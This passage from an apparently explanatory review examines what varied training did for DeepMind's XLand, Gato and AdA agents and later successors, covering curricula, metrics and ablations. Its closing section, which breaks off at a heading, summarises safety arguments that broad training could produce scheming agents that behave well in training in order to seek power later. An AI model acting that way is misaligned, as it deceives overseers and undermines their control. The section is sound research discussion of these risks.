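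The XLand agent's policy never received the reward as an input, so the agent had to judge from the image whether its goal was satisfied. The reward still shaped the agent's weights during training, and one of the value estimates used for training received the previous reward. By contrast, the bandit agents of Wang and colleagues performed at chance when they could not see their reward.

### A network designed for these goals

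The recurrent part of the network processes the images without access to the goal. A second part, which Stooke and colleagues call the goal-attention module, uses the goal to select relevant information from the recurrent part's memory. The team also trained the network to predict which statements in its goal were currently true, and these predictions feed into the goal-attention module.

The module uses a simple fact about goals joined by "or". If a goal g has options g₁, g₂ and so on, and V* is the best possible return, then

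V*(g) ≥ V*(gᵢ) for every option gᵢ,

because a policy that pursues one option earns at least as much when the other options also count. The network estimates the return for the whole goal and for each option separately. Suppose it estimates 300 for the whole goal and 400 for the second option. These estimates are inconsistent, so the module bases the agent's next action mostly on the second option, and training pushes the estimate for the whole goal up towards 400.

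When an XLand agent drops one option for a better one, its varied training may be part of the reason, but the researchers also designed the network to compare options.

### Which tasks the agent trained on

A goal picked at random is usually too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The team therefore put each proposed task through three tests, using ten episodes played by the agent and ten by a policy that acts at random. Call the agent's return R and the random policy's return R₀. With the thresholds that the paper gives as examples, a task passes if

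P(R > 450) < 0.1, so that the agent has not already solved it,

P(R > R₀ + 2) > 0.9, so that the agent is clearly better than random play, and

the average of R₀ is below 5, so that random play does poorly.

With only ten episodes, the first test means that the agent never scores above 450, and the second means that it beats random play by more than 2 in all ten. Four invented tasks show how the tests work:

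| Task | Random policy's average | Agent's ten returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere that is in plain view | 1 | 500 to 800 | Rejected as solved |
| Carry a cube up a ramp to a coloured floor | 0 | 20 to 300 | Accepted |
| Bring together two objects from distant rooms | 0 | 40 twice, otherwise 0 | Rejected as too hard |
| Keep an opponent in view in a small room | 60 | 100 to 300 | Rejected because random play scores well |

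The actual runs began with looser settings. A task was rejected as already solved only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten episodes, and the second test required only one episode clearly better than random play. These thresholds changed during training.

The second test excludes any task on which the agent never scores, so the agents trained on almost no impossible tasks. The reward was also never negative. Agents trained this way have little reason to learn when to stop trying, so persistence on a hard task would not show that they can tell a difficult task from an impossible one.

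### Scoring an agent on thousands of tasks

As on DMLab-30, raw scores on different tasks are not comparable, so the team divided the agent's return on each game by a reference score. This score was the game's Nash equilibrium value, the highest return that a mixture of agents from a trained pool could guarantee against any mixture of co-players.

They then ordered the normalized scores from lowest to highest and read off percentiles. A 10th percentile of 82% means the agent got at least 82% of the reference score on nine tasks out of ten. Participation is the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward, even for a single step.

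These measures favour breadth. If a specialist scores 100% on four of ten tasks and 0% on the rest, while a generalist scores 30% on all ten, the specialist has the higher average, 40% against 30%. But the specialist's median is 0% and its participation is 40%, compared with 30% and 100% for the generalist. Stooke and colleagues count one agent as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile from 0 to 50 and strictly better at one or more of them, so the generalist ranks higher.

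### Populations and generations

The team used population-based training, as Espeholt and colleagues had done with IMPALA, but also varied the thresholds for choosing tasks, so each agent in the population had its own training tasks. Every 100 million steps, the procedure searched for a pair of agents in which one did at least as well as the other on a separate set of validation tasks, and clearly better overall. It replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its thresholds and current tasks, and changed some of the copy's settings at random.

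The team trained five generations in this way. The best agent from each generation joined the pool of co-players, which at first contained only a player that never moved and one that acted at random. It also joined the trained agents that set the reference scores on the validation tasks, and it served as the teacher for the next generation. Each new generation started with untrained networks. For its first four billion steps, it combined ordinary reinforcement learning with distillation, in which it learned to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities.

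The first two generations trained on a different reward, called self reward-play. It pays the agent for making its goal true and then for making it false again, over and over:

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|.

Suppose the goal is to have the black cube on the orange floor. An agent that puts the cube there at step 50 and leaves it earns 850 under the ordinary reward but only 1 under self reward-play. An agent that moves the cube on or off the floor every 50 steps earns 450 under the ordinary reward and 18 under self reward-play. The team also set the discount factor to 0 at each change, so only the next change counted towards the return and the agent learned to make it happen quickly.

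Stooke and colleagues adopted self reward-play because the ordinary reward discourages exploration. An agent that cannot see its reward may lose it by moving something, so it does better to leave things alone. Self reward-play made the agents explore far more, but it did not teach them to keep a goal satisfied.

The team designed the distillation to pass on only the useful part of this training. A student copied its teacher only at steps where the student had not just received reward, so it learned how the teacher reached a rewarding state but not what the teacher did next. This probably mattered most for the third generation, which trained on the ordinary reward but whose teacher had learned to leave rewarding states.

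Self reward-play also complicates the claim that the agents experiment. DeepMind pointed to episodes in which the agents changed the state of the world until their goal was met. But the first two generations had earned reward for changing the state of the world, and each later generation copied the one before, so some of this behaviour could come from that reward rather than from the variety of tasks.

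### Scale and results

Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind. That is about 65 episodes per task on average. At the paper's reported speed of 50,000 steps per second for each agent, this training takes about 46 days. Some of the Procgen agents needed 10,000 levels to close their generalization gap, so 4,000 worlds is not unusually many, and most of the variety in XLand came from the games.

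The final test used 1,678 held-out pairs of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. None of the test worlds appeared in training, and neither did any of the test games, even with the colours of the objects swapped. The zero-shot scores were:

| Measure | Best agent after generation 2 | Best agent after generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
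| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

Participation was already high after two generations of self reward-play. The three generations on the ordinary reward mainly improved the agents' scores on tasks where they could already earn some reward.

The agent earned no reward on the remaining 5% of tasks, which Stooke and colleagues judged impossible even for a human. Most of these required the agent to make an unwilling co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics fault had put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward on all the other tasks, but this is a less demanding standard than it sounds because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

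The median of 112% is relative to reference scores for the test tasks, which came from a fixed pool of players. The pool included the two trivial players and agents from earlier in the project, some of which had trained on simpler versions of XLand. A score above 100% means that the new agent beat that pool, but it does not show how the agent compares with a human or with the best possible play.

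The test tasks were new, but they came from the same generator as the training tasks and used the same objects and relations. By Kirk and colleagues' classification, this is the easier kind of test. The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator was likely to produce. The final agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 on these.

### What happened when the team removed parts of the training

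In the first set of comparisons, agents started from scratch, as in the first generation. With the full method, they reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing any one of the task tests, self reward-play or its change to the discount factor lowered participation significantly. When the team removed all three, the agents learned no meaningful policy.

The second set resembled the third generation, in which agents first copied a teacher and then trained on the ordinary reward. The team compared 10th-percentile scores after 20 billion steps:

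- Without population-based training, the best agent scored about 20% lower.
- Replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one as well cost roughly another 30%.
- Removing only the task tests from the full method cost about 65%.

The team also continued training the fourth generation while the fifth trained. The fifth overtook it even though both had trained for the same length of time, so starting a new network with a good teacher worked better than continuing to train the old one.

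The tasks that passed the tests also became harder over time. From the third generation onwards, they had stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. The agents also had to change more about the world before they earned any reward. The team had not programmed any of these trends.

The agents without the task tests could draw on the same enormous range of games and worlds but did far worse, so having varied tasks available was not enough, and agents also needed tasks that suited their current ability. None of these comparisons measured the effect of breadth itself, because the XLand team did not vary the number of training games to see how scores on held-out tasks changed, as Cobbe and colleagues had done with the number of CoinRun levels.

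## 2022: Gato, one model trained on records of 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato. The XLand agents, a year earlier, had learned mainly from reward. Gato learned without reward, through behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to predict the actions in recorded play. With a single set of weights, Gato played Atari games, explored DeepMind Lab, stacked blocks with a real robot arm, captioned images and held simple conversations. The 604 tasks appear to be 596 control tasks plus eight collections of text and images.

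### Turning everything into tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It takes in a sequence of units called tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model the tokens are pieces of words, but Gato also needed tokens for what an agent sees and does:

- Text becomes word pieces, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a row of squares, each 16 pixels wide and 16 high. A small network turns each square into a list of numbers that takes up one place in the sequence.
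- A button press is already a whole number between 0 and 1,023.
- A joint angle or motor command falls into one of 1,024 equal intervals between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Sensor readings can lie far outside −1 to 1, so Reed and colleagues first compressed each reading x:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(25,601).

A reading of 1 becomes about 0.455, which is encoded as token 32,744. The formula distinguishes small values more finely than large ones. A rise from 1 to 2 moves the result by 35 intervals, but a rise from 100 to 101 moves it by half an interval.

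Each time step in a recording consists of the observations, a separator and then the action. An image of 80 by 64 pixels is split into 20 squares of one token each, so with the separator and one button press the step takes 22 tokens. Gato's context, the most it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens, or about 46 such steps. In some environments a single observation takes more than a hundred tokens, so fewer than ten steps fit.

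### Learning to predict the action

Training minimizes

L = −Σ mₗ ln p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where p is the probability that Gato gives to token sₗ after reading the tokens before it. The switch mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato never learns to predict images or sensor readings. If the recorded agent moved left and Gato gave that move a probability of 0.25, the loss for the token is 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. The formula contains no reward.

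*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that in behaviour cloning the learner receives only the action the expert chose. In the distillation used for XLand, by contrast, the student copied its teacher's action probabilities.

Gato had 1.2 billion weights and trained for about four days. Like the DMLab-30 network, it got no task label, and many tasks share the same body and controls. Suppose a simulated figure must walk in one task and run in another. If Gato happens to begin slowly, those slow steps enter its context and suggest that the task is walking. To prevent such mistakes, the team began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another episode by the same agent on the same task. In tests, they prompted Gato with up to 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

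The prompt tells Gato which task it faces, as the coloured border does in the two-version Breakout, so Gato's scores can't be used to tell whether it would try to find out for itself if it weren't told.

### What copying can and cannot teach

Most of Gato's control data came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, usually on one task each. If Gato searches a maze or tries again after a missed grip, the simplest explanation is that it is imitating specialists that did the same. The specialists learned these behaviours from their own rewards and training tasks, so Gato could have acquired them even if the variety of its 604 tasks had no effect.

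The team also filtered the recordings, keeping only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's best sustained average. The specialists had recorded about 20,000 episodes of each Atari game, but the published data contain about 1,240 per game, so the filter probably removed more than nine in ten. This filtering keeps episodes in which a second attempt succeeded and drops most of those in which the agent kept failing. A model trained to imitate the remaining episodes can learn to retry, but they include few cases in which stopping would have been better.

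Some experts also had information that Gato did not. In BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks on a grid, the recordings came from a program that used extra information to find the best solution, so it never had to look for anything.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) analyses a similar situation. In the branching path of Ghosh and colleagues, for example, the goal might be ten steps to the left or right, with an expert that knows which. A model trained to imitate recordings of the expert picks a side and keeps going, because the expert never turns back in the recordings. If the model reaches the wrong end, it has no example to follow, because the expert never went to the wrong end.

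DAgger, in which the expert gives the right action for every step the learner takes, is the usual remedy for a clone that strays into unfamiliar situations. Here it makes exploration worse, because for the same steps by the learner, the expert answers "left" in half the episodes and "right" in the other half. The learner comes to choose at random at every step, and a random walk would need a hundred steps on average to reach either end.

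Cloning can teach exploration if the recordings contain it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) proposes training a model on an agent's whole learning history, in order, from clumsy early episodes to skilled late ones. To predict the next action, the model has to infer how the agent is improving. On a new task it should therefore explore first and then settle on what works, as *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes. The model is still copying when it explores, but it is copying a learning algorithm. Reed and colleagues had recorded their specialists during training, so they had such data, but the filter removed the early failures and Gato's context was too short to hold many episodes.

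### Scores against the experts

For each simulated task, the team set random play at 0% and the specialist at 100%, and averaged 50 episodes. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. Its averages varied widely between groups of tasks:

| Group of tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| BabyAI | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 87.0% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 68.0% |
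| Procgen | 60.8% |
| Atari, 51 standard games | 30.9% |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies), from images | 26.3% |

These are training tasks, so the scores measure how much Gato could absorb, not how it handled something new.

Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari recordings did so on 44. On the other seven, the specialist agents that produced the recordings had played below human level, so the Atari-only network did as well as its data allowed. Sharing the network with hundreds of other tasks therefore greatly reduced performance on Atari, as it had for Espeholt and colleagues.

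Larger models lost less performance from being trained on many tasks at once. Models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights were trained on the same amount of data, and the larger ones scored much higher on the training tasks. Reed and colleagues stopped at 1.18 billion because the model had to control a real robot 20 times a second. Even at that size, they had to shorten its context to a single step on the robot. The model therefore had no record of its last attempt and could not have chosen to try something different, so its retries on the robot would not count as persistence.

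In the only zero-shot control test, this robot had to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes. Gato did about as well as an agent trained by behaviour cloning on that task alone.

### Four tasks held out of training

To test whether Gato could learn a new task quickly, the team removed four tasks from its training data. They had hoped that a demonstration in the prompt would be enough, but in early trials on new environments, prompting made no significant difference, which they attribute to the short context. They instead fine-tuned the model, training its weights further on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task.

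They used the 364-million-weight model and varied what it had learned beforehand. The comparison was a network with no pretraining.

| Held-out task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on the same group only | Pretrained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | best | second | no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | best, by less | second | worse than no pretraining |
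| Collecting apples in order, DeepMind Lab | near the maximum | near the maximum | some benefit |
| Atari boxing | no benefit | no benefit | no benefit |

On boxing, the network with no pretraining seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data. Pretraining on other Atari games did not help either, although they were the training data most closely related to boxing.

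In the two tasks where training on the full mixture worked best, the agent receives sensor readings rather than images. These results are the paper's best evidence that training on one kind of task helps with another, but the team tested only one task from each of four groups. They also reported the highest running average reached during fine-tuning, which inflates every score.

In the robot experiments, Gato matched the expert it was imitating after ten demonstrations with the unfamiliar blocks, and did better after 100 to 1,000. A model trained by imitation can outperform its teacher without inventing anything, for example by leaving out the teacher's occasional mistakes. In another test, the team changed the task from stacking red on blue to stacking blue on green. Gato succeeded 60% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations plus some simulated ones. A network trained from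 scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Training on related tasks evidently helped a great deal, but adding unrelated data did not, at least at the size tested. When the team repeated the block-stacking test in simulation with different pretraining, the model trained only on stacking data did best overall, ahead of the one also trained on games, text and everything else.

### "The Game is Over"

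The day after The Next Web (2022) ran an opinion piece dismissing Gato as a collection of tricks, Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the Gato team, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He argued in the thread, which The Next Web reprinted, that solving the problems of scale would deliver artificial general intelligence. His idea of scale included better memory, more kinds of data and more efficient computing, as well as size.

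The Next Web's writer compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 separate games. The blue-on-green result counts against this comparison, because a stored game would not have made a new one so much easier to learn. But the comparison fits Atari boxing well. Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, made the point more carefully in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool* (2022). He argued that Gato can do many things, but that a general system would adapt to tasks unlike its training, and researchers were still far from that. Two of de Freitas's co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, declined to predict whether Gato would lead to such a system.

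In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus objected that larger models kept making the same baffling errors and that success on some problems does not guarantee success on others. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind colleague of de Freitas, who saw little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would bring human-level generalization.

De Freitas and his critics disagreed about whether transfer between different kinds of task grows with model size, which the Gato experiments did not measure. Of the three sizes tested, larger models did better on training tasks and adapted faster to new blocks, which is transfer within one kind of task. Reed and colleagues compared different pretraining data only in the middle-sized model. De Freitas was extrapolating from the results on model size, and his critics were pointing to the results on pretraining data.

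### Later generalist models

Gato's Atari scores are a counterexample to the claim, made in the survey *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023), that generalist agents perform significantly better than specialists trained on single tasks. The strongest later results come from models limited to one kind of task, such as DeepMind's SIMA agents for video games, whose training also began with behaviour cloning.

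In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) used Gato's design but trained the agent only on robot manipulation, covering 240 tasks on several arms. They took a version trained on fewer tasks and fine-tuned it on the same 500 demonstrations used for Gato. It stacked a blue object on a green one 88% of the time, against Gato's 60%. On a range of new tasks, single-task agents built on powerful image-recognition networks did very poorly even with 1,000 demonstrations per task, while the full RoboCat did well with 500.

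This suggests that training on many related tasks helps more than training on tasks of every kind, but the evidence is not conclusive because RoboCat also processed images differently, learned to predict future images and received a picture of the goal. On the standard stacking benchmark, RoboCat scored 80%, the specialist 79% and Gato 78%.

Without fine-tuning, the limited version of RoboCat never succeeded at stacking a blue object on a green one with the real robot, or at lifting with a new type of arm with a three-fingered hand. Fine-tuning raised its success rate on the new arm to nearly 80%. RoboCat's context covered only about three time steps, so, like Gato on the real robot, it could hardly have used the result of one attempt to choose the next.

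## 2023: XLand agents that adapt over repeated trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), an XLand agent from DeepMind whose memory covered several whole attempts at a task. DeepMind trained it by meta-reinforcement learning, as with the bandit agents of 2016, but in a three-dimensional world with billions of tasks.

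### Rules that the player has to discover

XLand 2.0 adds production rules to the 2021 version. Each rule has a condition, such as "a yellow sphere is near a black cube", and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces the old objects.

The goals are simpler than in 2021. Each is a single relation or its opposite, such as "hold a black cube". The difficulty comes from the rules, because the world may contain no black cube until the agent makes one. The task generator picks a goal and then a chain of up to four rules that leads to it. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up objects the agent needs and produce only useless ones. An agent may therefore make its goal impossible to reach by triggering every rule it can.

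The generator also sets how much the player knows about the rules. It may hide a rule completely, so that the player knows only that it exists, or hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. It may also name the objects in a condition but hide the relation between them, so that the player does not know, for example, whether the objects must touch or just be near each other.

### The world resets, but memory does not

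AdA plays each task for several trials of 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. After each trial the world returns to its starting layout, except for the direction the player faces. AdA's memory carries over between trials and is wiped only when the episode ends. Training episodes had one to six trials.

In an invented task with 30-second trials, the agent's goal is to hold a black cube. Bringing a yellow sphere to a purple pyramid makes the black cube, but bringing it to a purple cube destroys both objects. An agent that tries the purple cube first earns nothing in the first trial. In the second, it tries the pyramid, holds the black cube after 20 seconds and earns a reward of 1 for each of the remaining 75 steps. In the third, it goes straight to the pyramid, holds the black cube after 8 seconds and earns 165. An agent without memory of earlier trials has to guess again each time.

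Unlike the 2021 policy, AdA receives its reward as an input, along with its last action, its goal, any visible rules, and the number of trials left. It can therefore learn from the reward which of its actions worked.

Its memory is a transformer that stores its own internal activity from recent steps. This gives it an effective reach of 1,800 steps, enough for six trials of the maximum length.

### Choosing tasks by prediction error

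The team generated a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance, far more than any agent could play. In the thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Minqi Jiang argues that choosing tasks at random works less well as the space of tasks grows, because useful ones can become harder to find. Jiang's method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of tasks the agent still seems able to learn from. On the easy mode of Procgen, the method significantly reduced the generalization gap in 7 of the 16 games.

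The best possible return on these tasks is unknown, so Bauer and colleagues estimated regret from the size of AdA's prediction errors. If v is AdA's estimate of the return still to come, the error at step t is

δₜ = | rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ |.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and AdA expects a return of 40. If it earns 1 and its next estimate is 39.4, the error is almost 0. If the objects it needs vanish and its estimate drops to 0, the error is 40. The team averaged these errors over the last trial only, because large errors in earlier trials may just mean the agent is exploring. They then compared the average with the usual value for that trial number.

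The archive held 1,000 tasks. In one draw out of five, the procedure took a task from the archive and trained AdA on it. Otherwise it tried AdA on a new task without training. If the new task had a higher error than the lowest-error task in the archive, it replaced that task.

Prediction error is an imperfect proxy for regret. An agent that always fails a solvable task and has learned to expect failure has almost no prediction error, even though its regret is large. ACCEL's estimate of regret failed in a similar way in keys and chests.

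AdA's training also began with distillation, from a smaller agent trained from scratch. Neither agent trained on self reward-play, so that reward cannot explain any experimentation by AdA, though it might for the 2021 agents.

The main version of AdA had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play at the game's normal speed. Training took five weeks, including one week for the teacher.

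### Scores over more trials

The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, with new worlds and new games. They scored AdA by dividing its reward in the last trial by the best reward achieved by a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. With more trials, AdA's scores rose across more than 80% of the task set. The largest gain came from the second trial, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice the number used in training. With a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials.

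AdA's weights were fixed, so the gains must come from what it remembered of earlier trials. The gains do not show whether it had discovered the rules, because the layout is the same in every trial and an agent that learned only where the objects are would also improve.

The team trained a separate agent on a mixture of solo and two-player cooperative tasks, and its scores rose on almost 90% of the cooperative test tasks. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of this agent did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random. The team took this as evidence that the copies divided the work, but some of the difference may come from the random partner getting in the way or triggering a dead end.

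### The comparison with people

The team wrote another 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with 100 people on them. The human players first practised on 23 other tasks. People cannot erase their memories between episodes, so each person played each task with only one number of trials, between one and eight. The median scores of AdA and the human players rose at a similar pace with more trials.

The title's claim of human-timescale adaptation rests on this result, which has several weaknesses. Human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also published a version of the results that scaled each group's scores to its own maximum. Although AdA did not train on these 30 tasks, the team used its scores on them to choose its training settings. The human timescale also covers only the minutes of play during the test and excludes the centuries of simulated play beforehand.

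AdA and the human players differed on a few tasks. Only AdA managed one that required careful handling of eight objects on a high plateau. The Spacer Tool task, which only the players solved, requires bringing two objects close together. Lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues point out that training tasks almost never called for a tool, and AdA's learning within the episode did not make up for that lack of practice.

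### Did AdA experiment?

In the hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates it and another destroys the objects needed to make it. In episodes of one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and ended up with either the cube or a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly, and with eight, its last-trial score was close to the fine-tuned agent's. Bauer and colleagues call this "hypothesis-driven" exploration and report the same pattern in many of the hand-written tasks. They measured the rising scores, but their account of how AdA explored comes from watching selected episodes.

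An experiment with demonstrations gave stronger evidence. The team wrote four tasks that look identical at the start but have different hidden rules, like the two versions of Breakout. In the task that requires bringing together two objects of the same colour, AdA normally tried several objects until it found the rule. The team then let an expert control the player during the first trial while AdA received the same observations. From the second trial, AdA triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. It therefore skipped the search when it already had the information, which is what the coloured border tests for. However, AdA might have just repeated what it saw, and in tasks with three or more rules it tended to remember only some of them and went on searching.

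AdA did not appear to give up early reward to gain information. It can see how many trials are left, so an agent willing to make that trade should sometimes score lower in the first of eight trials than when it has only one. AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases. The team suggests that this may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged giving up early reward, because AdA earned reward in every trial and later rewards counted for less. In most of these tasks, trying combinations is also the only way to earn any reward, so AdA never had to choose between information and reward as clearly as the bandit agents of Wang and colleagues did with the eleventh arm.

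Repeated trials give AdA a reason to try something different after a failure, a reason earlier agents often lacked. The team did not count how often AdA did this. AdA also could not leave a task early, and the generator built each task around a chain of rules leading to the goal, so training never taught AdA when to give up.

### Which comparisons isolate breadth

The team also trained versions of AdA with one part of the method changed, in most cases the agent's capacity or the choice of tasks.

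| What the team varied | Effect on held-out scores | Did the range of available tasks differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent memory or a transformer | the plain recurrent agent failed to adapt | no |
| Random choice of tasks or a curriculum | random choice did far worse | no |
| 6 million to 265 million transformer weights | larger was better, especially with more trials | no |
| Memory of 600 to 4,200 steps | longer was better, especially with more trials | no |
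| Up to 6 or up to 24 trials in training | 24 was better in long episodes | no |
| 200 million or 25 billion tasks | the larger pool was better | yes |
| One empty room or 4,000 worlds | larger models kept improving only with many worlds | yes, but so did the test tasks |

As in 2021, a large pool of tasks was not enough without a curriculum. When the team trained every model size with the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million transformer weights, so a larger model is not always a better use of computing power.

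The comparison of task pools comes closest to testing breadth. Both pools came from the same generator, and the agents had the same teacher, test and 25 billion steps of training. The agents trained on the larger pool scored higher, especially on low-scoring tasks, and the gain was greater for the larger of the two models tested.

This was not an effect of practising on 125 times as many tasks, because the agents trained on only a small part of even the smaller pool. Each task that passed the team's filter ran for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps covered at most about 11 million tasks, or about 1.3 million if the lengths and numbers of trials were evenly spread.

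The main difference between the pools was how often the same games and worlds repeated. The small pool combined 50,000 games with 4,000 worlds, and the large one combined 500,000 games with 50,000 worlds. Over 1.3 million tasks, an agent would see each game about 26 times and each world about 325 times in the small pool, compared with two or three times and about 26 times in the large one. Less repetition leaves less to memorize, which would also explain why the larger model, which can memorize more, gained more from the larger pool.

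The result is good evidence that variety improves performance on new tasks from the same generator. It comes from one training run per agent, but when the team trained a smaller AdA five times, its scores varied little. The numbers of games and worlds increased together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. It also measured only scores, so it cannot show whether the agent with more varied training experimented more.

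To try to separate the effect of varied worlds from the effect of the number of tasks, the team gave the single empty room 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects. But each group of agents took a different test, and their teachers had different histories, as the team acknowledges.

### Open versions and successors

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers built their own versions. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) moved the goals and production rules to a two-dimensional grid that runs at millions of steps per second. They published four sets of at least a million tasks each, with dead-end rules and irrelevant objects as in XLand 2.0. In their main experiments, the agent was not shown the goal or the rules.

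They trained a recurrent network in the same way as Duan and colleagues and gave it 25 trials on each test task. It performed far below the best possible level, and on the most varied set of tasks it still did so after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had. When they left some kinds of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on tasks with those goals than on its training tasks, even in the simplest set. In another experiment, they told the agent its goal and the rules and trained it on 65,536 tasks. It solved simple new tasks but scored close to zero on the hardest fifth.

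These results show that training on millions of varied tasks does not guarantee adaptation. They don't contradict the AdA results, because the network had neither the transformer memory nor the curriculum that Bauer and colleagues had found important. The test on kinds of goal missing from training is also harder than AdA's main test, whose tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

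Researchers still use the grid version. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses it to test agents that set their own goals in training. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the program's access to every hidden rule, which lets it calculate the steps that solve a task.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) varied the physical problem itself in *Kinetix*. In their two-dimensional world, the agent controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. They trained agents for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels and tested them on 74 held-out, hand-designed levels. The agents solved most of the small levels on the first attempt and fewer of the medium ones. On the large levels, they improved only slowly and unevenly.

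The benefit of prioritised level replay in AdA's training may not carry over to other collections of tasks, since in Kinetix replay gave no improvement over choosing levels at random. Kinetix instead used a curriculum that scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level the agent wins half the time scores 0.25, and one it always or never wins scores 0, which filters out the many random levels that are impossible.

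Kinetix also measured how broad training affects an agent's later learning on a particular task. In one level, a car has to reverse away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The broadly trained agent reached it about 5% of the time without having trained on the level, and did so reliably after a little further training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 levels. Broad training more often made learning faster, and in one case it made learning slower. Agents in Kinetix can see everything relevant and need no memory, so these results concern transfer of skills and provide no evidence about experimentation.

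Recent studies suggest that the benefit of more training tasks depends on the agent's design and on what varies between tasks. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a planning agent called Skipper and a simpler baseline both improved steadily on new tasks as the number of training tasks grew, while two other designs behaved much as they had with 50 tasks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) and *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) apply training over repeated episodes to language models.

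*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies environments and reward functions separately, whereas the AdA experiment increased the variety of both together. The paper's agents move around a small coloured grid, where they have to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. Training on more environments or more reward functions improved their performance on new tasks, but the gap between training and test performance closed only when they trained on a varied mixture of both.

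## 2019 to 2023: how arguments about scheming and power-seeking used these results

Researchers who warned about scheming in these years relied on claims about what varied training does to an agent, but few of them used results from the agents described so far. They mostly argued that training on many tasks favours general heuristics over memorized answers, that these heuristics combine into the pursuit of a goal, and that the goal comes to reach beyond the current episode. An agent with such a goal, they argued, would have a reason to behave well in training so that it could gain power later.

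Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that diverse environments encourage networks to learn to search for good actions. In his essay series *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo considered how general skills might develop. He returned to the subject with Chan and Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on the XLand agents soon after DeepMind announced them in 2021. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra described a hypothetical model trained on a wide range of difficult tasks. Carlsmith gave the most detailed treatment of scheming itself in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

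| Text | Claimed effect of varied training | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | makes learned search more useful than fixed rules | a simplified formula, board games, evolution |
| Ngo's essays | develops skills that carry over to new tasks | language models and human evolution |
| Kokotajlo | gives agents simple general strategies that should improve with scale | the XLand agents |
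| Cotra | forces a model to learn principles instead of memorizing | language models, contrasted with single-game agents |
| Ngo and colleagues | removes some accidental goals but may reinforce others | mostly language models, with XLand as a sign of growing generality |
| Carlsmith | none claimed, but diverse tasks are a condition of his estimate | mostly theoretical argument |

### Varied tasks and general heuristics

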